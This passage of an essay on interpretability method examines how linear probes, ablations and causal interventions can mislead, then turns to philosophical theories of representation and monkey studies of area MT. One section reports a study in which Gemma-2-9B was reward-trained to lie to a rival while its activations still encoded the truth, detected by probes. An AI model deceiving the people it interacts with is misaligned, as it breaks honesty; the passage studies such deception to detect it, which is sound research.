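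Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the property has a standard deviation of 1, and the network doesn't use a direction whose standard deviation is 0.001. Sampling noise alone gives this direction a covariance of about 0.00001 with the property. Its variance is only 0.000001, so ordinary least squares gives it a weight of about 10. A direction the network uses might have a standard deviation of 10 and a covariance of 8, for a weight of 0.08. The probe then points almost entirely along the unused direction. This barely affects its predictions, because the unused direction typically adds 0.01 to a prediction, compared with 0.8 from the used one. Ridge regression with λ = 10,000 reduces the two weights to about 0.00001 and 0.079.

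Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B, from which they decoded people's years of birth. They copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's name to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which chooses a direction by its effect under intervention. The errors in the table are mean squared errors and can be compared only within a network.

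| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the search's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

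In Llama-2-7B, intervening along the best decoder's direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Testing only that direction would therefore suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of birth years, even though intervening along another direction in the same layer halves the error.

Testing the probe on new data does not reliably catch the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on names outside the training set. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe decoded new sequences about ten times better than the ridge regression probe but still had no effect on the output. When the researchers fitted the least-squares probe to every possible sequence, 92% of its squared weight fell on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error.

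They recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one that works best under intervention. They chose the ridge probes in the table the same way, without separate data for the final comparison. But with only about a dozen candidates per network, selection is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The results cover a single language model, and the theory applies to regression on continuous properties, while most probes are classifiers.

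When a study compares architectures, the probe's regularisation penalty should be set separately for each network. State-space models seem to spread their variance more evenly than transformers, so the same unregularised probe could find a usable direction in one and a nearly inactive one in the other.

### Labels that coincide

A probe can also learn the wrong property when two properties agree on all of its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this in a game where the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival. Ally trials alone therefore cannot show whether a probe has learned the true bit or the prescribed answer. On rival trials, where the two always differ, a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the true bit has an AUROC of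 exactly 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. The last layer still encoded the truth on rival trials, because a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 there as a truth detector. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations, averaged over three training runs, which could easily be misread as a sign that the model had lost the truth or had started to encode it in reverse. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial also had twice as many examples, some of them labelled rival trials.

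Training a new probe for each condition can also produce a false dissociation. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts. Separate probes for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the rival the separate probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. If the conditions had been different architectures instead of prompts, the 0.080 would have looked like a reversed encoding.

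A fixed probe can also fail. When Jayabahu transferred one to a version of the game where Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, its score fell to 0.282, while new probes scored 1.000. Reporting both kinds of probe, and training each on cases where the competing properties disagree, is safer.

### Ablations that leave the information in place

Suppose two hidden units both encode the temperature, and a probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction sets the first unit to zero. If the network reads only the second unit, its output stays the same and the temperature seems to have no role.

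As in amnesic probing, a new probe trained on the edited activations would find the second copy. *Refit the Probe* is named after this check, and is the current version of a preprint that Jiang (2026) first published as *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*. If the new probe succeeds, the property is still available, so the unchanged output doesn't show whether the network needs it.

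Jiang tested Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M on two tasks after fine-tuning. In the parity task, the model processes zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open. Jiang first removed only the probe's direction, at the layer where the probe did best. Jiang then repeated the removal with new probes, up to 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, at the first layer where a probe did almost as well as at the best layer. The table shows how much of each model's above-chance accuracy was lost.

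| Model and task | One direction removed | Up to 256 directions removed | As many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.02% | 89% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 3.6% | 71% | 2% |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.7% | 71% | 10% |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 18.6% | 92% | 42% |

The first row appears to show a clean dissociation, with a probe accuracy of 97.9% and a loss of 0.02%. The larger removal shows that Mamba relies heavily on this part of its state. Even that removal was incomplete, since a new probe still got 63.5% on parity, where chance is 50%. Only 4 of the 16 networks reached chance before the limit.

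Removing more directions makes a null result more believable but a positive one harder to interpret. In Pythia's bracket task, removing 256 random directions reduced accuracy by 42%, because they make up a third of the layer. The results also varied widely between the four training seeds, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia on parity.

Jiang now attributes the preprint's original finding that Mamba had no fragile layer to a mismatch in the tests. Jiang had trained some probes on one set of activations and made the ablations on another. The first version reported that Pythia depended on its middle layers in the bracket task, where removing one direction lowered accuracy by about 81%, and that no single direction mattered in Mamba. This conclusion about architecture did not hold when the probes and ablations used the same activations. The largest loss was then 46% in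 Mamba, at layer 19, and 30% in Pythia, at layer 7.

The old title referred to a second claim, that Mamba and older recurrent networks kept the relevant information in a late layer for parity and built it up gradually for brackets, while transformers did the reverse. In the current version's summary of the four-layer networks, every architecture comes close to its best parity score only in the last layer. For brackets, the transformer gets there in its first layer and the state-space models in their second or third. The averages over seeds still lean towards the old claim, but the transformer's parity scores in the third layer range from 0.27 to 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang also predicted in advance which pattern three new tasks would show. None of the predictions held for both architectures, and Jiang withdrew the claim that the type of task predicts the pattern.

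Choosing the "best" layer can also create a spurious difference. In the bracket task, probes were perfect on several layers of the four-layer Mamba, so the choice depended on how ties were broken. For two seeds, the tie-break selected the third layer, where removing the direction reduced accuracy by 12% to 14%. For the other two, it selected the fourth, where removing the direction did not reduce accuracy. Jiang now uses the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

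Unequal training had a similar effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters. A probe for the type of the innermost open bracket was near chance in one Pythia run and reached 0.808 in a Mamba run. The difference looked like an effect of architecture, but the Pythia run had also learned the task less well. When Jiang compared the models at similar task accuracy, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.87 in both.

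Jayabahu is more cautious about an incomplete removal. Ablation had the same effect on models trained by reward to lie and on models merely told to lie, but the secret bit could still be decoded afterward. Jayabahu therefore concludes only that the test cannot distinguish the two kinds of model, not that both use the bit in the same way.

### Components that compensate

In the example with two copies of the temperature, both copies are always present. A network can also have a backup that does nothing until something else fails, which researchers call self-repair.

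Let *t* be the temperature above 20 °C. A main unit holds p = t, and a later unit computes whatever the main one has missed, b = t − p. The network's output is p + b. In a room at 25 °C, three runs give these values:

| Run | p | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| p set to zero | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| p set to zero and b held at its intact value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ablation suggests that the main unit is useless, although it supplies the whole output in every normal run. Holding the backup at its intact value reveals the main unit's direct effect. The total effect is zero because the backup cancels any change to *p*, so the claim that the network "doesn't use" *p* is true of the total effect but misleading about the direct effect. It also doesn't follow that the network doesn't use the *temperature*, because the backup gets it by another path.

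A network can partly compensate for a removed component even without a dedicated backup. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, and in a simplified version each state is divided by its length. Suppose two attention heads each add 2 along the direction that favours the right answer, and the rest of the stream adds 3 at a right angle to it. The length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the answer gets a score of 4/5 = 0.8. If the length stayed the same, removing one head would halve the score to 0.4. But removing the head also shortens the stream to √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6, so the score is about 0.55, and rescaling alone has made up more than a third of the expected loss.

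Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several families of language models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). When they ablated single attention heads, the rest of the model often compensated for part of the lost effect. The final rescaling was one cause. The amount of compensation varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected. This matters for claims about opposite use because, when the model overcorrects, removing a head that supports an answer makes the answer *more* likely, so the head appears to oppose it.

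Comparing total and direct effects helps detect self-repair, as does removing the suspected backup together with the main component. However, both approaches can put the network in states that never occur when it runs normally, such as the last row of the table, where *p* and *b* are zero in a hot room.

### States the network never visits

Interventions easily produce unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although both original states were in it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying coordinates will eventually do this for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that edited states differed measurably from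 natural ones for three common methods: adding a difference between averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search.

Some of these differences are harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of a component, replacing 2 with 7 won't affect the output, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that cancels out by the last layer doesn't undermine a claim about the output, but it could still undermine a claim about a layer in between.

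A small network that Grant and colleagues constructed shows how an edit can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Its state has four numbers (a, b, c, d), and three units read it:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

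| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer "A", but in the first B state that answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the network uses the direction between the averages. If a second network differed only in giving unit 3 a negative weight, the two networks would agree on every natural input, but the same edit would push their outputs in opposite directions. A researcher would then report that the networks use a matched representation in opposite ways, though they differ only in a unit that neither uses on natural inputs.

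An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends on a signal from the context. After the edit, the first B state gives "C" once this signal exceeds 0.75. According to the weights they list, a natural state would need a signal above 1.25. Testing the edit only with signals below 0.75 would miss this change.

One possible fix is to move each edited state to the nearest point between natural states of the intended class. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two A states. All three units are zero there, including unit 3, which was active before, but the network now outputs "B", so the test goes from a misleading success to a null result. The network classifies both A states as "A" but not their midpoint, so a point between natural states can itself be unnatural.

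Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the training of alignment search. For each edit, they average natural states that have the values the edited state is supposed to have, and penalize the edited state's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. In a synthetic task, using the penalty alone reduced a measure of the difference between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the alignments also worked better on classes outside the training data. The method reduces harmful and harmless differences alike, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to distinguish them. In the meantime, it helps to check whether an edit activates units that are inactive on natural inputs, and to repeat the edit in varied contexts.

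### More than one explanation that fits

A test can also work as intended and still leave several explanations possible. Suppose a fan switches on when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5, and both units are 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one. A circuit with only h₁, a circuit with only h₂, and the whole network all reproduce the fan's behaviour perfectly. If one team studies this fan and reports the h₁ circuit, and another studies an identical fan and reports the h₂ circuit, their papers will seem to describe different mechanisms.

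In 2025, Méloux and colleagues looked systematically for multiple explanations of the same behaviour, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Large models allow far more candidates, and a search usually stops at the first good one. Researchers comparing two networks should therefore test each for the circuit found in the other before calling them different.

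The same problem affects tools that replace part of a network with something easier to read, such as transcoders. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) examines how a replacement can give the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. For example, suppose a network computes |x| with two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and x = 3 appears very often in its training data. A replacement trained with a sparsity penalty might have a feature that activates only when x = 3 and always outputs 3. The replacement's output is correct for that input, but its mechanism wrongly implies that the network doesn't use its positive unit there. Changing the input to 3.1 exposes the mistake, because the network's output rises to 3.1 and the special feature no longer applies. Checking how outputs change, as well as whether they match, rules out many replacements of this kind.

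### Is a 3.6-fold gap real?

Suppose a researcher finds that a probe recovers a yes/no property with 90% accuracy, but that removing the probe's direction changes only 25% of a model's answers. Because the first number is 3.6 times the second, the researcher concludes that the model encodes much more about the property than it uses.

The two percentages have different scales. If both answers are equally common, a probe that guesses will be right 50% of the time, so 90% accuracy is four-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The second percentage should reach only about 50% at most, because a model that relied completely on the property and then lost it would have to guess, and about half of its guesses would match its old answers. A change of 25% is therefore about half of the largest expected effect. Rescaling the two percentages this way reduces the ratio between them from 3.6 to about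 1.6.

The next step is to train a new probe on the edited activations. If its accuracy is 75%, halfway between chance and perfect, the edit left much of the information in place. Since the edit still had half of its largest possible effect, this result is not evidence that the information is unused.

If the new probe gets 50%, and removing random directions changes almost no answers, the remaining gap still has to be explained. The researcher could replace the model's state at the probed token with the state from an input that has the opposite answer. If nearly all the answers switch, the model depends on that state, and the ablation probably missed information that a linear probe can't read. If only half of them switch, the state may decide the answer on half of the prompts, while the other half depend on information elsewhere in the text. The ablation would then make the model guess on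 half of the prompts, which would change a quarter of all the answers and match the 25% in the report. In that case, the model uses the property fully under some conditions and not at all under others.

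## Whether use is part of what a state represents

So far, "representation" has meant any internal activity that varies systematically with a property of the input. Many philosophers of mind would find this definition too broad. For them, a representation has content, meaning that it is about something and can misrepresent it, and this content may depend on how the representation is used.

Imagine two species of small animal that live among the same snakes. Each has a detector cell that fires when a snake is near, and the two cells respond to exactly the same sights and make exactly the same mistakes. In the first species, the firing makes the animal run away. The second species eats snakes, and there the firing makes the animal run towards the snake. One argument that the firing means different things in the two species goes like this:

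1. What a state represents depends on how the system uses it.
2. The two species use the state differently.
3. So they do not share a representation, only a physical pattern.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. Content could depend on use and still be the same under two different uses, just as a rectangle's area depends on its width but two rectangles of different widths can have the same area. The argument needs the stronger premise that *every* difference in use makes a difference in content. That seems much too strong, because an animal that learned to run from snakes slightly faster would then have a new representation. A defender of the argument has to explain which differences in use matter, and theories of content disagree about this.

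### Information, consumers and tasks

The informational view gives use the smallest role. Its best-known defender, Fred Dretske, built his theory on natural signs, which carry information as smoke does about fire. According to Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, he proposed that a natural sign becomes a representation when carrying that information is its function. Both detector cells carry the information that a snake is near, and each species presumably has its cell because of that information, so on this view the firing means the same in both. Use may help explain how the cell got its function, but the firing represents whatever the cell has the function of indicating.

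The best argument for this view is probably that it makes sense of learning. Suppose an animal of the first species learns that the snakes are harmless and good to eat, and begins to chase them. We would naturally describe this as a new response to the same information. If the content had changed along with the response, that description would be wrong, and it would be harder to say what the old and new behaviour have in common. The view also explains why both behaviours work, since running away from a snake and running towards one are each useful only if a snake is there.

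The main difficulty with this view is that the cell carries information about many things at once, including snakes, long moving shapes and a certain pattern of light on the eye. If a garden hose also sets it off, someone could claim that the cell means "snake or hose" and is never mistaken. If the cell's function is to indicate snakes, then firing at a hose is a mistake. But only what the rest of the animal does with the firing seems to give the cell that function rather than the function of indicating long shapes.

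Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from the mechanism that uses the representation, which philosophers call its consumer. She defines a thing's function historically, as roughly what things of its type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. A thing can fail at its function most of the time. The blink reflex, for example, is often useless, but it has spread because it sometimes keeps something out of the eye. The truth condition of a descriptive representation is the condition that must hold for the consumer's normal response to fulfil its functions as designed. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help me stay dry in the way that beliefs normally help only if there is an umbrella in the closet. This allows for error, because a representation can occur when its truth condition doesn't hold.

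Theories that derive content from biological function are called teleosemantic, and *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the idea to monkeys' alarm calls. A call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. The argument gets its best support when this account is applied to the detector cells. Running away helps only if there is danger, and approaching helps only if there is food, so the firing might mean "danger" in the species that runs away and "food" in the species that approaches. If the snake had just been killed, the firing would then be false in the first species and true in the second.

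However, this result doesn't clearly follow from the theory. One could also hold that in both species the condition is the presence of a snake, and that the danger to one species and the nourishment to the other are background facts. Philosophers have long disputed whether consumer-based theories give grounds for choosing between such descriptions. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) treats this kind of indeterminacy as one of the standard objections that a theory of content has to answer.

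On Shea's own account, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a "task function", meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The task is escaping from snakes in the first species and catching them in the second. Use therefore determines which behaviour needs explaining, and the correlation that explains it determines what the component represents. If the correlation with snakes explains both the escapes and the catches, the two cells have the same content despite their different uses.

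This seems the most plausible treatment of the argument. It lets us accept the weaker form of the first premise without accepting the conclusion. It also allows for the cases Shea discusses, in which one brain processes the same representation differently in different contexts. Such cases would be impossible if every change in processing produced a new content.

The second premise is also less obvious than it looks, because effects with opposite signs can serve the same function. A warmer room gives the fan more power and the heater less, and both changes bring the room back towards 20 °C. On a theory that looks at functions, the two networks use the hidden unit for the same purpose *because* its weights have opposite signs. The two species do have different purposes, since one is escaping and the other is feeding. A measured reversal of sign is therefore not enough to establish the second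 premise, and a defender also has to say what each output is for.

Finally, the conclusion understates what the species share, which is more than a physical pattern. Even if the contents differ, the two cells carry the same information, and either animal could in principle use it as the other does.

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* suggests a way to avoid the question. It treats the physical states that do the representing as real, but holds that the content we assign them depends on our explanatory purposes. On such an account, a biologist who studies how the eye detects snakes might give both cells the content "snake", while one who studies feeding and defence might give them different contents. Neither would have to be wrong, because there need be no further fact about what the cells represent.

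### Describing and directing

Millikan's paper also suggests a middle position. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or an inventory. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the error is in the bag's contents if it is a shopping list and in the list if it is an inventory. The shopping list is directive because the world is supposed to conform to it, while the inventory is descriptive because it is supposed to conform to the world.

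Some simple representations both describe a situation and direct action. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call describes the situation (there is food here) and directs the chicks (come here and eat). The call leads straight to action, and the chicks presumably don't first form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and infer what to do. Millikan calls these "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

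The detector cells appear to be of this kind. In both species their firing describes the same situation, that a snake is near, but it directs the first species to flee and the second to catch the snake. This would explain why both answers to the original question are tempting.

Whether the distinction between description and command settles the question depends on where the descriptive half gets its content. If the content comes from information, as Dretske proposed, the problem mostly goes away, because the description is the same and only the command differs. On Millikan's theory, the distinction makes the question more precise but doesn't settle it. The descriptive content comes from the conditions under which the consumer's response succeeds, so we still have to choose between "snake" and "danger". She also holds that "content is an aspect of attitude", so on her view there is no neutral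 content to identify first and then combine with a command.

Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core principles of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. There would then be no purely descriptive states that two systems with different goals could share.

Millikan thinks purely descriptive states exist but need more machinery, because an animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal and work out what to do. A third species might run from snakes when it has eaten and hunt them when hungry. Its detector cell would feed a mechanism that also responds to hunger, so the same firing could lead to either response. It is much more natural to say that this cell represents only the snake, because no single command goes with it. By this standard, a language model that judges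 the same sentence under many different instructions is closer to the third species than to the first two, and its representation of the sentence more plausibly has content that does not depend on any one use.

The directive half also needs a justification. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation rather than just a cause. A heart reliably distributes oxygen and a spinal motor neuron makes a muscle contract, but neither represents a command to do so. Ward calls such states triggers. She proposes that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. For instance, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can represent grasping because it can produce a grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions and around objects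 of different shapes.

Ward developed this test for purely directive states, but it can also be applied to the snake detectors. If the firing always makes the first animal jump backwards, it is a trigger, and there is no command to compare with the other species. If the animal runs, climbs or hides depending on where the snake is, the firing can represent the outcome of getting away. In the fan and the heater, the hidden unit has only one effect on the power, so by this test neither network contains a command. The opposite weights would then change what the unit causes, but the unit would have no directive content in either network.

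### Criteria for language models

Most of these theories were written with animals in mind. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns some of what they share into tests for neural networks. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as parts that different theories can adapt, not as a complete definition.

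The information criterion uses a probe. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum of information. Suppose that rooms are equally likely to be warm or cold, which makes H(Z) one bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about whether the room is warm.

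The use criterion requires an intervention that makes the information less available to the later part of the network but leaves everything else in the activations unchanged. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. Since nobody knows exactly how the later part decodes the property, Harding requires the intervention to make *every* plausible successful probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but regards the full list of requirements as an open problem.

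The fan and heater networks both meet Harding's criterion, because setting the hidden unit to zero in a warm room gives both devices the wrong power. The lights network does not meet it. The criterion thus makes use part of representing, but it depends only on *whether* the network uses the information. A loss of performance doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers a device's power, so by these criteria the fan and heater networks represent the same property.

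The sign does matter for identifying errors. For Harding, a state misrepresents the input if it leads the later part of the network to treat the input as though it had a property that it lacks. Suppose a faulty sensor sets the hidden unit to +5 in a room at 15 °C. The fan speeds up and the heater turns down, as they would in a warm room. Recognising the error requires knowing how each network normally responds to warmth, but both networks make the same error of treating a cold room as a warm one.

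On Harding's account, a state represents something only relative to a task. For example, the hidden unit of the constant-speed fan represents the temperature for the task of running its display, but not for the task of setting the fan's speed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that claims about representation are much less general, and so explain less, when each one holds for a single task. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

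The objection has some force for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. If a model's activations represent sentiment when it classifies reviews but not when it corrects their spelling, it would be useful to say what stays the same. Researchers can do this and keep Harding's distinction by reporting the information the activations carry in both tasks separately from how the model uses it.

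### World models

Li and colleagues adopt much the same arrangement in their definition of a "world model", which they formulate for a network split into f₂ ∘ f₁. Let *W* be the world, such as a room, and let α be the process that turns the world into input, such as a set of sensors. The activations contain a world model *M* if a simple function *g*, applied to the activations, gives the same result as a simple description φ₁ of the world itself:

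g ∘ f₁ ∘ α = φ₁.

In the fan and heater networks, *g* adds 20 to the hidden unit and φ₁ gives the room's temperature. The equation doesn't contain f₂, the part that produces the output, so the fan, heater and lights networks all contain the same world model.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input. If the temperature is just the average of the sensor readings, none of these small networks has learned a world model in this sense. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function recovers it from the output. This is the first condition that depends on the readout. The temperature can be recovered exactly from the output of the fan or heater network, so only the lights network, which doesn't use the temperature, has an emergent model of it. The condition is meant to exclude models that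 the task requires, so it works as intended when it excludes the fan and heater networks, but it doesn't test whether a network uses its model.

A separate condition covers use. A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output can be calculated from *M* by a further function φ₂. For the fan, φ₂ gives *T* − 20, where *T* is the temperature, and for the heater it gives 20 − *T*. The two networks therefore have the same *M* but different functions φ₂, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion. Li and colleagues exclude cases like the lights, where the output never varies.

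Such an equation could hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs, so Li and colleagues suggest also testing it on activations that no ordinary input produces. They cite an experiment in which Radford and colleagues fixed the value of the sentiment neuron, and the network generated negative reviews at 0 and positive ones at 1. A network with the opposite readout would generate positive reviews at 0 and negative ones at 1, but by this definition the neuron would still be a model of the reviewer's mood.

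### Content from relations alone

Another proposal, in Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025), tries to explain what a state represents without referring to a readout. A string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music depending on the program that opens it, but Lässig argues that a brain state that amounts to consciously seeing a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. If so, something inside the system must determine the content without an outside decoder. He suggests that the relations between the system's parts might do this.

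He tested the idea on networks that recognise handwritten digits and have one output neuron for each digit. He tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit without looking at any images. For every pair of output neurons, he calculated how similar their incoming weights were. He averaged these similarities over five networks with known labels, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons in a new network and chose the one whose similarities best matched the averages.

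For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, this method identified every neuron correctly in all ten test networks. For networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38% correctly, compared with 10% by chance. It also worked well between networks with hidden layers of different sizes. It became more accurate relative to chance as he used more neurons. With only two, it was no better than guessing, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in both directions.

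These results show that training leaves a recognisable pattern of relations, but they are weaker evidence that relations *fix* content. The labels came from outside, through the five reference networks, and the method assumed that the neurons stood for digits. Lässig replies that his decoders discover structure instead of imposing it, and that a more general decoder might also infer the context. But the two kinds of network classified digits almost equally well. If relations fixed content, the neuron for "7" would have a much less definite content in the standard networks, even though it did the same job there.

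The experiment also doesn't show that content is independent of whatever follows. The neurons Lässig identified are the last in the network, so nothing follows them, and the weights he compared are the readout of the layer before. Reversing the sign of all those weights would leave the similarities unchanged, so the method would give every neuron the same label as before, even though the reversed network would pick the digit that the original scored lowest (ignoring the constants added to each score).

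This approach gives no answer for the fan and the heater, because a single hidden unit has no relations to other units. Networks A and B have two hidden units each, which is still too few for Lässig's method. Applying the general idea to them anyway would give both networks the same contents, because the relations within their hidden layers are identical.

Relations between internal states may need a use as well. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that such a relation represents a relation between things only if some operation in the system uses it. Attention does this when it compares a query with a key, because the result depends on how the two are related. If no operation in a network compares two states, the distance between them may still mirror something in the world, but it doesn't represent anything. On this view, use helps determine which relations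 among a network's activations have content.

### Two experiments on monkeys

Neuroscientists have observed changes in readout that are harder to classify than the snake detectors. Two studies examined the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to the direction of motion.

In *Neural correlates of perceptual learning in a sensory-motor, but not a sensory, cortical area*, Law and Gold (2008) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and report it with an eye movement. During training, Law and Gold recorded from MT and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps turn information about motion into a choice of where to look. As the monkeys became better at detecting weak motion, the responses of LIP neurons to motion changed along with the improvement, but the responses in MT did not change in the same way. Law and Gold concluded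 that the monkeys had learned to interpret the sensory information better, not to represent it better.

This is awkward for the view that every change in use changes content. A new connection between motion and eye movements hardly seems enough to change what MT's activity represents, and Law and Gold assume in their conclusion that it represented motion all along. Someone who holds a consumer-based theory can accept that the content stayed the same, because MT has other consumers and a much longer history than the experiment.

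In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) used a drug to inactivate MT while monkeys judged the direction of motion. Inactivation either severely impaired the monkeys' judgements or had little detectable effect, depending on what they had recently trained on. They suggest that training shifts the readout of motion between MT and lower visual areas.

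Harding's use criterion implies that, in this task, MT represents motion after one kind of training and may not after another, even if its neurons respond to motion throughout. Few neuroscientists would describe it that way. The informational view avoids the problem because it doesn't require MT to affect this particular task. Millikan's theory avoids it because functions depend on history, so MT can keep the function of guiding behaviour by motion while another area guides that behaviour. The experiment therefore counts against tying content to *current* use, but not against tying it to use over a longer history.

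Like the work on artificial networks, both studies measure what a stage of processing carries separately from what later stages do with it. They find that training can change how later stages use the information without a corresponding change in what the earlier stage carries. Law and Gold's result is close to training a new output head on a frozen encoder, and the drug in Liu and Pack's study acts like an ablation.

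Several differences limit the comparison with artificial networks. Law and Gold could record only a small sample of neurons, so they could have missed a change elsewhere in MT, whereas a researcher who freezes an artificial encoder knows that it hasn't changed. Silencing a region with a drug is much cruder than removing one direction from a layer. Later areas of the brain also send signals back to MT, so encoding and readout can't be separated as cleanly as two layers of a transformer. Training changed how well the monkeys used the information from MT, or how much they depended on it, but neither study found a reversal of sign, in which the same activity would come to favor the opposite choice.
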